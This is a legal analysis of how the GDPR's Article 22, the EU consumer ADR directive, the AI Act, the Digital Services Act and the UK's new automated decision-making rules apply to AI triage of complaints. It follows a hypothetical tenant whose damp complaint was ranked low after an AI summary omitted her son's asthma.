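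The authority set five conditions that a body must meet to use automated risk selection without a specific law. The body must investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination beforehand, and keep checking for it afterwards. Consequences may follow only after meaningful human intervention, and the selection must not automatically have other significant effects. People must also be able to find out about the selection, at the latest when they get the final decision, although the body can sometimes give less detail to protect its enforcement work.

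This mostly favoured the government when applied to tax. When an official checks a selected return, the resulting bill falls outside Article 22. When the rules do not select a return, the bill is fully automated and has legal effect, so it needs a legal exception. But choosing not to check the return has no significant effect of its own, because the bill follows the figures that the taxpayer, their bank or their employer supplied. The authority warned, however, that selecting the same people year after year could add up to a significant effect.

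Dutch law has a general exception for automated decisions by public bodies, but it excludes decisions based on profiling. The exception also leaves each body to devise its own safeguards. The authority considers this invalid because the law is supposed to bind the body. The safeguards must then come from other legislation. In many cases the General Administrative Law Act is enough, as it requires careful preparation, reasons and a way to object. A complaint body that relies on the exception for legislation should check that the law contains safeguards as well as permission.

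Two less prominent points in the advice are relevant to the tenant. The authority expects a public body to select a case for manual assessment if the body might hold relevant information that its software can't take into account. A detail on page four that never reaches the urgency tool is a good example. The authority also says a body can't use a selection rule whose criteria nobody can properly check, such as the weights in a neural network, because the person affected might then have no effective way to challenge it in court. Taken literally, this would rule out many language models for selection. The ministers' replies to parliament did not address this consequence.

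### The government's reading and its main critic

The government welcomed the advice. In a letter published as the Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2024), three state secretaries told the lower house that automated selection needs no extra legislation if consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. They inferred that the great majority of government processes involve no prohibited automated decisions. Members of parliament had asked for a list of possibly unlawful algorithms, but the state secretaries decided against a separate inventory, citing the existing public register of algorithms. They accepted that each process needs its own assessment.

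An MP then asked whether the authority was being more lenient than the EU court. The state secretary for justice denied this in a reply published as the Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025). The state secretary read SCHUFA broadly, accepting that a decision can be automated even when a human formally makes it, if the result depends mainly on a score. The reply was meant to defend the government's position, but a complainant could use it against a body whose staff routinely follow a tool's output.

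Fatma Çapkurt, a lecturer in constitutional and administrative law at Leiden University, argues in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (2025) that three of the authority's five conditions have no bearing on whether Article 22 applies. Checking for discrimination and telling people about the selection are important duties, but a body can fulfil them and still make solely automated decisions. In Çapkurt's view, the authority confused the conditions for responsible selection with the legal test.

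Çapkurt also objects to the emphasis on what officials know about the tool. Article 22 sets no standard for their knowledge. It is meant to stop a single score from settling the matter, so the score's influence on what the official does is more important. In the tenant's case, someone who read her whole letter would probably correct the ranking even if they knew nothing about the classifier, while an expert on the classifier who read only the summary would not. Some knowledge of the tool is still useful, because a reviewer who knows that it ranks summaries has a reason to open the letter.

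Another disagreement concerns ordinary checks. Çapkurt accepts that benefit applicants can expect officials to verify the facts, but argues that a profiling score alone should not determine whether they check. If it does, the choice to investigate is probably a solely automated decision. This is close to the State Advocate's position. The authority's view seems more reasonable when officials request one missing document, and Çapkurt's when they visit someone's home.

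Two Dutch cases in the article show how much the answer depends on the facts. In 2023, Amsterdam tested an algorithm called the Slimme Check (Smart Check) on 1,582 applications for social assistance. Applicants could opt out, but none did. The algorithm marked 408 applications as worth investigating, and staff then used a six-question checklist to decide which of those needed a closer look. Çapkurt concludes that the algorithm's score probably did not determine the result, so Article 22 probably did not apply. The city dropped the tool after the trial because it could not rule out bias.

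The other case involves a risk model that the Dutch benefits office used until 2020. Staff knew that the applications they received had high scores but not why, and some said they might have searched extra carefully for evidence to confirm the risk. In 56 cases, the score was the only reason the office put forward an address for investigation. But the office kept such poor records that nobody can now reconstruct how the scores affected individual families. Çapkurt calls this the weak point of Article 22, because without records of how staff used a score, nobody can show that the score decided the case.

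The article also criticises the authority for overlooking the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Profiling can interfere with that right even when a human makes the decision, and any interference needs a sufficiently clear basis in law. A complaint body that has passed the Article 22 test still has to check whether its profiling interferes with the right and, if so, whether it has that legal basis.

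Van Marum and Struycken (2025) gave the government's answer in July 2025 in *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)*. The two state secretaries saw no contradiction with the EU court, but they agreed that the five conditions do not fully match Article 22, explaining that the authority wrote them for situations the article does not cover. They acknowledged that the rules on automated selection were not yet settled, and that nobody had definitively established what makes human intervention meaningful. They also agreed that without transparency people can't tell what part a selection tool played, but they refused to publish the full list.

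### Why complaint triage differs from tax selection

Tax software selects people for more scrutiny, whereas complaint triage software flags cases as urgent so that they get help, and the others wait or get a refusal. This difference undermines much of the reassurance in the Dutch advice.

The advice relies on an official looking at the selected cases before anything happens to them. A taxpayer who isn't selected doesn't need this protection, because their bill matches their own return. The tenant isn't selected either, but she gets nothing she asked for, and the person who might have noticed the mistake is busy with urgent cases. The automated decision makes her wait, and the wait begins as soon as the software ranks her case, so no human reviews the decision before it affects her.

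The authority's reason for calling an ordinary check insignificant doesn't fit the tenant either. A taxpayer whose error is found loses only money they were never legally entitled to, whereas the tenant, if her complaint is justified, loses time in which the landlord might have repaired the bedroom.

Whether delay is significant is harder to judge. The authority did not consider a later tax bill significant, and a complaint body could fairly argue that everyone in a queue waits and someone has to be last. It could also argue that the landlord caused the damp and the software only left her in the ordinary queue.

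Suppose a complaints body opens 50 cases a week, and a complainant has 600 routine cases ahead of hers. If staff took complaints in order of arrival, she would wait 12 weeks. With triage, urgent cases that arrive later take 20 of the 50 weekly places, leaving 30 for routine cases, so she waits 20 weeks. Triage therefore accounts for eight weeks of her wait. If the tool had flagged her case as urgent, staff might have opened it in the first week.

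The low ranking makes her wait eight weeks longer than she would with no triage, and about 19 weeks longer than she would with a correct ranking. The body would probably prefer the first comparison, but the second seems fairer, because the body has chosen to give urgent cases priority and she missed out on it because of the software's ranking. The Ola and Uber rulings offer some support. They concerned how software distributed work among drivers, and triage similarly distributes staff attention, which is scarce.

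Whether a 19-week delay is significant depends on what can happen in that time. For a complaint about a £40 parking charge, it would be irritating but probably no worse than a late tax bill. For a child who has already needed hospital treatment twice, it raises the chance of serious harm, and the Dutch authority says that increased risk can be significant in itself. The authority also looks at how a type of decision could affect people, so a housing complaint body that knows some of its damp cases involve sick children can't rely on most delayed cases turning out to be harmless.

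On this reasoning, an automated low ranking probably has a significant effect when waits are long, some complaints involve health, safety or loss of income, and nobody looks at the low-ranked cases while they wait. It probably doesn't when it only changes the order in which staff read the day's letters. SCHUFA concerned refusals rather than delays, so it doesn't settle whether a delay can be a significant effect, and a court could apply a stricter test.

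### Four triage results under the test

Screening out is the result most likely to fall under Article 22, and routing is the least likely. The table assumes that the tool affects an identifiable person and uses the wide reading of "decision".

| Result | Does software alone decide? | Is the effect legal or significant? | Does Article 22 probably apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing to a team | Often | Usually a short delay | No, unless the label does lasting harm |
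| Low urgency score | Yes, if nobody reads the letter before the wait begins | Depends on the length of the wait and the possible harm | Yes, for long waits with serious risks |
| Screening out | Yes, if the refusal goes out automatically or staff only sign it | Usually, because the person loses the investigation | Yes |
| Recommended outcome | Yes in substance, if staff nearly always follow it without judging the case themselves | Usually | Yes, if the recommendation largely determines the result |

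Suppose the software sends the tenant's letter to the team for noise complaints, which passes it on a week later. This delay resembles the extra time and effort that the Dutch authority considers insignificant. Routing is more serious if the software sends her to a team for "persistent complainants" and that label affects how staff handle her next three complaints, because the effect lasts and recurs. The body should also check whether a wrong route could make someone miss a deadline.

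The simplest solution for letters with a low urgency score is to have a person read them before they are left to wait. If 200 such letters arrive each week and a quick reading takes five minutes, this adds about 17 hours of work a week. That might be cheaper than defending the tool in court, and the reader would catch details such as a mention of asthma on page four. As with any human review, the staff need the whole letter and the power to change the case's place in the queue.

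Screening out a complaint is the closest match to the automatic credit refusal in the GDPR's preamble. If the law gives people a right to have an eligible complaint investigated, an automatic refusal has a legal effect, so the body doesn't need to ask whether the effect is also significant. The legal effect is less clear where an ombudsman has wide discretion to turn cases away. But the person still loses access to a free service, and court may be too expensive. Exclusion is one of the effects the EU guidelines mention.

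Some refusals are clearly correct, such as when someone complains about a bank to a housing ombudsman. The Dutch authority doubts that a correct result often counts as a significant effect on its own if the decision gives reasons and the person can challenge it. But it also says that fully automated decisions with legal effect need an exception, even when they only apply fixed rules. A careful body could let software direct people to the right scheme while they fill in the form, and have a person decide every refusal that the complainant disputes or that requires judgement.

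A person who signs a refusal has not necessarily made the decision. According to the EU guidelines, as summarised by Van Marum and Struycken, that person must have the authority to change the decision, do more than make a token gesture, and consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who sees only an AI summary may not meet the last requirement. If the summary omits the reason for a late complaint, such as a stay in hospital, even a careful caseworker could wrongly refuse it. It is uncertain whether a court would call that decision solely automated, but the body responsible for it would have a weak defence.

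Recommended outcomes are the closest to the credit score in SCHUFA. Suppose a tool proposes rejecting the tenant's complaint, and staff accept 97% of its proposals. Careful staff would accept about that many if the tool were right 97% of the time, so the rate alone doesn't prove that they defer to the software. But if the tool is wrong in eight cases out of 100 and staff accept 97 of its proposals, they have accepted at least five wrong ones.

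In SCHUFA, the Court relied on how often a low score led to a refusal, and did not examine whether the banks had good reasons to follow the score. A complaint body whose staff accept 97% of the AI's proposals should expect to have to show that they reach their own view. Useful evidence would include notes that refer to details in the letter and a sample of cases in which staff decided before they saw the proposal. Without such records, nobody could reconstruct how the proposals affected decisions, as happened with the scores at the Dutch benefits office.

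Some consumer schemes make decisions that bind the trader, while many ombudsmen can only recommend a remedy. But even a recommendation can matter a great deal to someone with no realistic alternative. If the tool's proposal in effect ends the tenant's case, she loses her chance of getting repairs and compensation through the scheme.

### The proposal to reword Article 22

The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws intended to cut businesses' compliance costs. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement of when organisations may make them, while keeping the three exceptions. It would also have made clear that an automated decision can be necessary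 for a contract even if a person could have made it.

This would have helped lenders and insurers more than complaint bodies, which rarely rely on a contract with the complainant. A public ombudsman would still have needed legislation or explicit consent. The new wording might have made it clearer that Article 22 is a prohibition, although it would no longer have described the protection as a personal right. The main uncertainty about triage would have remained, because the proposal did not define "similarly significant".

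European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, opposed the change, saying it would weaken an important safeguard. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to have removed the change. The states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next step was three-way talks with the European Parliament and the Commission, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

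In early December 2026, Article 22 still applied in its original wording. The change could return during the talks, so a body planning a new triage tool should check the final text. It shouldn't wait for that text before doing its assessment, because the current prohibition applies from the day the tool goes into use.

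## The EU right to human review in consumer disputes, and the other EU rules that apply

The right to human review under Article 22 depends largely on whether a person played a real part in the decision, which an outsider can rarely establish. For consumer disputes, Directive (EU) 2025/2647 lets either side ask for a human review if the dispute body used automated means in its decision-making, even if a person made the final decision. Member states don't have to apply the directive until September 2028, and its wording is weakest on the decisions a body makes at intake.

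The directive amends a 2013 law on alternative dispute resolution (ADR), which means settling disputes out of court. It covers ADR entities, the bodies that a member state has officially recognised for disputes between consumers and traders. It does not cover a complaint about a tax office, because no trader is involved. The 2013 law also excludes non-economic services of general interest, which may rule out some social housing. If the tenant rents from a commercial landlord and her country has an ADR entity for tenancy disputes, she would rely on her country's own legislation, because a directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve.

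### What the directive requires of a dispute body

The new duties are in points (d) and (e) of Article 5(2). An entity that uses automated means in its decision-making process must tell both parties in advance, in a way that is clear and easy to find. Triage software may process a complaint within seconds of its arrival, so a notice in the acknowledgement letter would come too late. The complaint form is a better place for it, but consumers can also complain on paper, and someone who posts a letter may never have seen the form. Giving advance notice to the trader, here the landlord, is harder. An entity has to contact the trader once it decides to take a case, and by then its eligibility software has already run.

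Either the landlord or the tenant can then ask for a natural person from the entity to review the outcome. If the scheme's decisions bind only the trader, the landlord may have more reason to ask for a review, because a disappointed tenant can reject the result and go to court. The directive has no rule on whether a review can leave the person who asked for it worse off.

The entity must also tell the parties about the right to a review. This is a separate duty, so a line on the website about the use of AI is not enough.

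The reviewer must meet the standards that Article 6(1) sets for everyone who decides disputes at an ADR entity. They need knowledge and skills in resolving consumer disputes and a general understanding of law, which in cross-border cases includes the rules on which country's law applies. Under the 2013 provisions, they can't take instructions from either party, their pay can't depend on the result, and they must disclose conflicts of interest. Article 6(1) doesn't require them to understand the software or read the original complaint, so an expert in tenancy law could meet its standards while reviewing the tenant's case only from the AI summary, which leaves out the asthma.

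These standards protect the reviewer from pressure by the landlord or the tenant, but nothing in the directive requires the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the first decision. A caseworker who rejected the tenant's complaint with the help of an AI summary could therefore review that rejection. This would be a human review but not an appeal. It may be the only practical arrangement for a small entity with one qualified lawyer, but it is a poor safeguard if the caseworker believed the summary the first time.

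The rules also omit much of the practical detail, including how long people have to ask for a review, how quickly the entity must answer and whether it must give reasons. The 2013 directive and its amendments set minimum standards, so national parliaments can fill these gaps in their own laws and could also require a different reviewer.

### A lower threshold than Article 22

Suppose a caseworker reads the tenant's whole file, considers the software's proposal to reject her complaint, and then rejects the complaint for their own reasons. Article 22 does not apply, because a person made a real decision. The tenant can still ask for a review under the directive, since the proposal was part of the decision-making process. She doesn't have to prove that staff defer to the software or show that the decision affects her significantly, so the same right covers a dispute over a €40 parking charge.

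Like Article 22, the directive also covers software simpler than AI. The safeguards extend to technology outside the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

The negotiating history supports this wide reading. A working paper from June 2025, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), sets out the successive drafts side by side:

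| Point | Commission's proposal, 2023 | Member states' position | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the right applies | The procedure "was carried out by automated means" | The entity used automated means in its decision-making process | As the member states wanted |
| Who reviews | A natural person | A natural person from the entity who meets Article 6(1) | As the member states wanted |
| What the parties learn beforehand | No rule | The nature, role and potential risks of the software, except for high-risk AI | That the entity uses automated means |
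| Limits on the software's role | None | The preamble expected it to help the people in charge, not replace them | None |
| Decisions at intake | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The preamble includes them |

The member states replaced the Commission's wording, which might have covered only procedures that software ran from start to finish. But the parties lost some protection in the rules on notice. An entity can comply by telling the tenant that it uses automated means, without explaining that software summarises her letter or that summaries can omit things. She would then know that she can ask for a review but have little idea what to point out.

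The European Parliament wanted entities to ensure that parties "have access to review" by an independent and impartial person. The final text gives parties a right to *request* a review, so an entity might argue that it can refuse. That reading would make the right almost worthless. It is also hard to reconcile with the preamble to the 2023 proposal, under which parties who asked for a review would always have had access to one. A national law could remove the doubt by requiring entities to carry out any review a party requests.

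The directive's final text does not limit software to helping people, so it allows an entity to let software decide disputes alone. Article 22 still applies to such an entity, which needs an exception even if it offers a review under the directive.

### Decisions at intake and the word "outcome"

Recital 21, in the directive's non-binding preamble, is the main guide to which triage tools count as part of the decision-making process. It defines that process as actions that influence decisions on "whether or not to deal with the dispute" or on its outcome, and excludes purely administrative or technical tasks.

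Software that recommends an outcome or checks eligibility is clearly included. Some eligibility checks are mechanical, such as comparing a date with a time limit. Others need legal judgement, so software that does them is not performing a purely technical task. The directive adds more checks of this second kind by opening ADR to disputes with traders outside the EU who are willing to take part and who direct their business at the consumer's country. Evidence of where a trader directs its business may include the language and currency of its website or where it advertises. In a comment under *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 Amending the ADR Framework for Consumer Disputes*, on the website of the European Association of Private International Law, Marco Pasqua suggests that ADR bodies are taking on something like a court's task of deciding which cases it can hear.

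A summary influences the outcome if the person who decides the case reads it instead of the letter. Sending a complaint to the tenancy team is probably administrative. The urgency score is harder to classify because it affects when someone deals with the dispute, while recital 21 refers to whether they deal with it and with what result. An entity could reasonably call the order of its queue administrative, in which case the directive gives the tenant no right to challenge her ranking.

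Even if the summary brings the tenant's case within the directive, she has a right to a review of "the outcome of the ADR procedure", so she can't use it until there is an outcome. That may be after the winter she was worried about. The 2013 directive offers some help with the delay, because an entity must normally produce an outcome within 90 days of receiving the complete file. In the earlier example of a 20-week queue, she would wait longer than that, 140 days, before anyone opened her case. But the entity may say that the file was not complete until the landlord replied.

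If the entity screens her complaint out, she may have no right to a review. This depends on whether a refusal counts as an outcome of the ADR procedure, and several parts of the text suggest that it doesn't. Recital 21 lists decisions on whether to deal with a dispute separately from decisions on its outcome. Article 2 describes a procedure in which the entity proposes or imposes a solution or brings the parties together, and a refusal does none of these. Under the new Article 5(8), an entity that decides to consider a complaint then invites the trader to take part in "the ADR procedure", which suggests that the procedure starts after acceptance. The 2013 directive also has a separate rule for refusals, which requires the entity to give both parties its reasons within three weeks.

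The argument that the right covers refusals is mainly about purpose. Recital 21 names bias and opacity as risks of automation, and a person whose complaint is refused at intake is at least as exposed to them as one who loses after an investigation. For the tenant, a refusal is how the procedure ended. A summary on the blog Conflict of Laws describes the right as one to have "the process" reviewed, which would cover a refusal, but the directive doesn't use that phrase. The mention of intake in recital 21 doesn't settle the matter either, because even on the narrow reading it means that entities must tell people about software that screens complaints.

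The narrow reading fits the words better, but it has a strange result. Suppose software assesses 1,000 complaints for eligibility and staff, after considering each one, accept 800 and refuse 200. The 800 complainants whose cases were accepted can ask for a human review of whatever the entity eventually decides, because software influenced the decision to take their cases, but the other 200 can't, even though the software may have led staff to refuse them. Probably nobody intended this. The right had referred to the "outcome" since the 2023 proposal, the words about intake first appeared in a compromise draft of May 2025, and nobody adjusted the article to match.

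National lawmakers can close the gap by extending the right of review to "the outcome or a refusal to deal with the dispute". An entity can do the same in its own rules. Until one of them does, a person whose complaint is refused has to rely on Article 22, which applies only if software in effect decided alone.

Refusals deserve this attention partly because some of the permitted grounds are matters of opinion, such as whether a complaint is frivolous or vexatious. The directive also narrows one of the more mechanical grounds. An entity can still refuse a consumer who never tried to resolve the dispute with the trader, but it can't impose disproportionate rules about the form of that contact. If the tenant telephoned her landlord 11 times, software that looks only for a written complaint could wrongly screen her out.

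### When the right starts

The directive appeared in the Official Journal on 30 December 2025 and entered into force on 19 January 2026. The published text requires member states to pass their laws by 20 March 2028 and start applying them by 20 September 2028. The version signed that December, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2013/11/EU* (2025), instead gave deadlines of 26 and 32 months from entry into force, which would fall one day earlier.

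In December 2026, the right was more than 21 months away. An entity that buys a triage tool in 2027 will probably still be using it when the right begins to apply in September 2028. It would be sensible to require the supplier to keep the original letter, the summary and any recommendation together, because a reviewer will need all of them.

### When the AI Act treats a dispute tool as high-risk

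The AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk, and most of its duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. For stand-alone systems, Annex III gives an exhaustive list of high-risk uses. Point 8(a) includes AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts, and AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. Recital 61 limits the alternative dispute resolution category to procedures whose outcome has legal effects for the parties.

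In its draft guidelines, the European Commission takes this to mean that the outcome must bind at least one side. That covers a consumer scheme whose decisions bind only the trader, but not one that can only make recommendations, even if the tenant has no realistic alternative and the landlord nearly always complies. Whether an outcome is binding depends on national law, and one entity may produce both binding and non-binding outcomes. The directive on consumer disputes has no such limit, so a tenant using a scheme that only makes recommendations could have a right to human review even though the AI Act barely regulates the scheme's software.

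A tool stays in the high-risk class even if a person approves its results, because the Commission regards the tool's intended purpose as decisive. But a listed system can be exempt under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas summarises the four ways to qualify: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. The Commission wants all four read narrowly, and a system that profiles people cannot use any of them. Exempt systems must still go into an EU database, though with less information than before, according to the law firm Steptoe.

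The Commission's examples concern courts, but ADR bodies can use them as a guide. Software that assigns cases according to judges' specialisms and workload is not on the high-risk list. Software that sorts claims into types, such as contract or inheritance, may be on the list but qualifies for an exemption. It loses the exemption if it goes beyond technical checks and recommends whether a case is admissible, even if court staff review the recommendation. An eligibility tool at a binding consumer scheme is therefore likely to be high-risk, and a tool that drafts or recommends decisions almost certainly is.

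Summaries are a borderline case. A program that only transcribes a hearing is outside the list, but the Commission warns that this could change if it also summarises or selects the key arguments. A tool that extracts the relevant facts from a claim may qualify as preparation when used alone. If it feeds another tool that suggests a decision, the two count as a single system and neither is exempt, even if they were bought separately.

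None of the examples closely matches the urgency score. Deciding which letter to read first looks more like assigning cases than interpreting facts and law, so it is probably outside the list. If a court disagreed, the entity could not claim an exemption, because a score based on signs of illness would be profiling.

One of the exempt examples is a tool that compares a judge's draft decision with the case file and points out factual matters the draft seems to have missed, without suggesting how to resolve them. An ADR entity could run the same kind of check on a caseworker's draft. In the tenant's case, it might well have found the mention of asthma on page four.

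The Commission published these guidelines as a draft for consultation on 19 May 2026. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, it promised a final version by the end of the year, so an entity should check whether the examples are still in that version.

### Notice, explanation and the new dates

The AI Act's general rule on notice has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), providers of AI that interacts directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This would cover a chatbot that helps the tenant fill in a complaint form, but not software that reads her letter in the background, because she never interacts with it.

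An entity that uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people has a further duty to tell them so. The member states had wanted to drop the directive's own notice requirement where this duty applied, but the final text has no such exception, so an entity with a high-risk tool will have to satisfy both laws. A single well-written notice could probably satisfy both. The entity must also have staff with the necessary competence, training and authority oversee the tool. This duty concerns how the entity runs the system, and it does not give the tenant a right to have anyone review her own case again.

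She does have a right to an explanation. Under Article 86, someone affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, this right applies even when a human was involved, unlike the right under Article 22. The explanation would help the tenant prepare a request for review. If she learned that the software had proposed rejecting her complaint based on a summary that didn't mention her son, she would know what to put in her request.

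Most of the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. The rules for systems listed in Annex III, including dispute tools, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

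The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that makes a system high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A dispute body could argue that no such system legally exists before December 2027. A complainant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that this list already exists. The body's argument seems slightly stronger, but the body would lose little by giving an explanation anyway.

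If nothing else changes, people who use binding schemes will be entitled to notice and an explanation under the AI Act more than nine months before they are entitled to a review under the directive.

### What platforms must do under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has a stricter rule for complaints about online platforms' decisions, such as removing a post or suspending an account. Suppose the tenant posts photographs of the mould on a social network, names her landlord, and the network's software removes the post. Under Article 20, she has at least six months to complain to the network free of charge. The network can't decide her complaint solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. Small platforms are generally exempt.

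She doesn't have to ask for a person to be involved, because the law requires it for every such complaint. Under the consumer directive, people get a human review only if they know about the right and use it. But "not solely" raises the same difficulty as Article 22. A member of staff who supervises thousands of automated replies a day might meet the wording of Article 20 without looking at her photographs, whereas the directive requires a person to review the outcome itself.

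If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. These bodies must be impartial and have the necessary expertise, and they normally have 90 days to decide, but their decisions do not bind the platform. Article 21 has no rule on automation within these bodies. On the Commission's reading, their software would also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk list because their decisions aren't binding.

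The consumer directive may not fill this gap. Its recital 11 refers disputes over content moderation to Article 21, because the rules there are more detailed. But it also preserves a clause of the Digital Services Act that leaves EU consumer law intact, so it is uncertain whether the right to a human review applies to these disputes. A social media user is therefore guaranteed some human involvement when the company handles the complaint, but perhaps not at the outside body. The tenant has no such guarantee when she complains to her landlord, but will have a right to a human review at the ADR entity.

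### Which rule covers which triage result

The Digital Services Act doesn't help with the damp complaint because the complaint isn't about a platform's decision. Of the other three laws, only Article 22 is likely to apply to the low urgency score that harmed the tenant, and only if nobody read her letter before the wait began. To protect people in her position, an ADR entity could voluntarily offer a review of rankings. The table assumes a recognised ADR entity, and the last column applies only where the entity's outcomes bind at least one party.

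| Step | GDPR, Article 22 (in force) | Directive 2025/2647 (from 20 September 2028) | AI Act, high-risk rules (from 2 December 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot asks questions on the complaint form | Usually not: no decision yet | Notice and review, if the answers it records influence acceptance or the outcome | Usually not, but the person must know it is AI |
| The summary omits the asthma | Only as part of a later automated decision | Yes, if the person deciding relies on it; the review comes after the outcome | Perhaps exempt alone; not if it feeds a recommendation |
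| Routing to the wrong team | No, unless the label does lasting harm | Probably not: an administrative task | No, or exempt |
| Low urgency score | Probably, for long waits with serious risks, if nobody reads the letter first | Probably not | Probably not |
| Screening out | Yes, if software in effect decides alone | Notice, yes; review, uncertain | Probably, if the tool recommends refusal on more than technical grounds |
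| Recommended outcome | Probably, if it largely determines the result | Yes | Yes |

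## What the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and the United States require

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, including much the same Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The EU text forbids solely automated decisions with serious effects unless an exception applies, whereas the British text now allows most of them if the organisation gives people a way to challenge the result. Canada, Australia and the United States have no comparable national right, and their main rules cover only the government's own use of AI.

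### Permission with safeguards in the United Kingdom

A housing complaint body in England can now let software refuse complaints without a law authorising it or each complainant's consent. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using their data. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that the new articles are not retroactive, so the old rules still govern decisions made before February.

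The regulator describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026). The change matters most to people who never challenge a decision. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court held that Article 22 protects people even if they don't invoke it. In Britain, someone who receives an automated refusal and does nothing gets an explanation and little else. British courts may consider SCHUFA but don't have to follow it, because the judgment came after Brexit.

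If a significant decision relies even partly on health data or other sensitive information, software can make it alone in only two cases. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind the decision. The second is that there is a substantial public interest, and either a contract requires the decision or a law requires or authorises it.

This restriction is awkward for urgency scoring. It applies to a tool that reads the tenant's whole letter and moves her up the queue because of her son's asthma, which is health data, but not to a tool that ignores illness. The summariser in her case falls between the two, since it processed the sentence about the asthma but left it out of the summary. A body that wants to catch cases like hers could have a person decide the ranking with the tool's help, because the restriction covers only decisions without meaningful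 human involvement.

The other restriction concerns recognised legitimate interest, a legal basis for a list of approved purposes that an organisation does not have to weigh against people's rights. One of these purposes is safeguarding vulnerable people, so a private dispute scheme might use this basis to scan letters for signs of vulnerability. The scheme can do so only if a person makes any significant decision that follows. Public ombudsmen normally rely on their public task instead.

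Under Article 22D, ministers can also make regulations, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, that declare whether a particular kind of human involvement counts as meaningful or a particular effect counts as significant. They could, for example, decide whether a caseworker's approval of an AI summary is enough human involvement. They can also add to the safeguards, such as by setting a deadline for reviews, but can't amend the article that lists them.

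### Does the UK test cover triage?

The most detailed guide to the new articles is still a draft. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published it on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). In July, the ICO's *Technology* page listed the final version for winter 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the guidance as forthcoming, and no final version had appeared by early December. The older guidance remains available until the final version is published, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), although it explains an article that Parliament has replaced.

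The UK's data protection regulator has had a statutory duty since 12 May to prepare a code of practice on AI (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). The code will draw on evidence about AI agents that the regulator gathered in October and November, and the regulator will take the code into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026). On 30 September the regulator became the Information Commission, with the same role and powers (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). It still uses the initials ICO.

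In the ICO's draft on automated decision-making (ADM), *What is ADM?* (2026), the most useful example for complaint bodies is about a hospital. Software analyses incoming patients' symptoms, medical history and demographic details, and sorts the patients into urgency categories. The draft treats predicting urgency as profiling. If the hospital uses the prediction to triage patients without meaningful human involvement, that is ADM, and the safeguards apply.

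The software in the example decides who waits, but nobody is refused treatment. Software also made the tenant wait, so the example supports her argument that assigning someone a place in a queue can be a significant decision. The comparison isn't perfect, because a delay in a hospital can do serious harm within minutes.

The draft also says that using AI to summarise a meeting is usually outside the rules, because the summary is unlikely to have a significant effect. A complaint body might say the same of the tenant's summary. But the draft warns organisations to consider the decision, its effect and the human involvement together, because an organisation that identifies the wrong decision can easily misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point. A complaint body may be able to show that a caseworker made its eventual finding, for example, when the relevant decision was the ranking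 and possibly nobody was involved in that.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) defines a decision as a conclusion that follows some evaluation or analysis of personal information. It excludes the automatic application of a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a business accepts. A program that rejects every complaint older than 12 months may therefore not be making a decision, and a person it wrongly turns away because it misread a date might not be entitled to any of the four safeguards. The Dutch data protection authority reads EU law as covering fixed rules, which seems better for complainants because they lose an investigation whether a rule or a model rejects them.

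The draft counts more effects as significant. It treats refusing someone a public service as a legal effect, and it lists health and access to housing among the areas where effects may be significant. A decision that hardly matters to most people may be significant for those at risk, such as children. Unless an organisation is confident that it can tell who will be seriously affected, it should apply the safeguards to everyone. This applies well to a queue of damp complaints, where the summaries may omit illnesses that would help show who is seriously affected.

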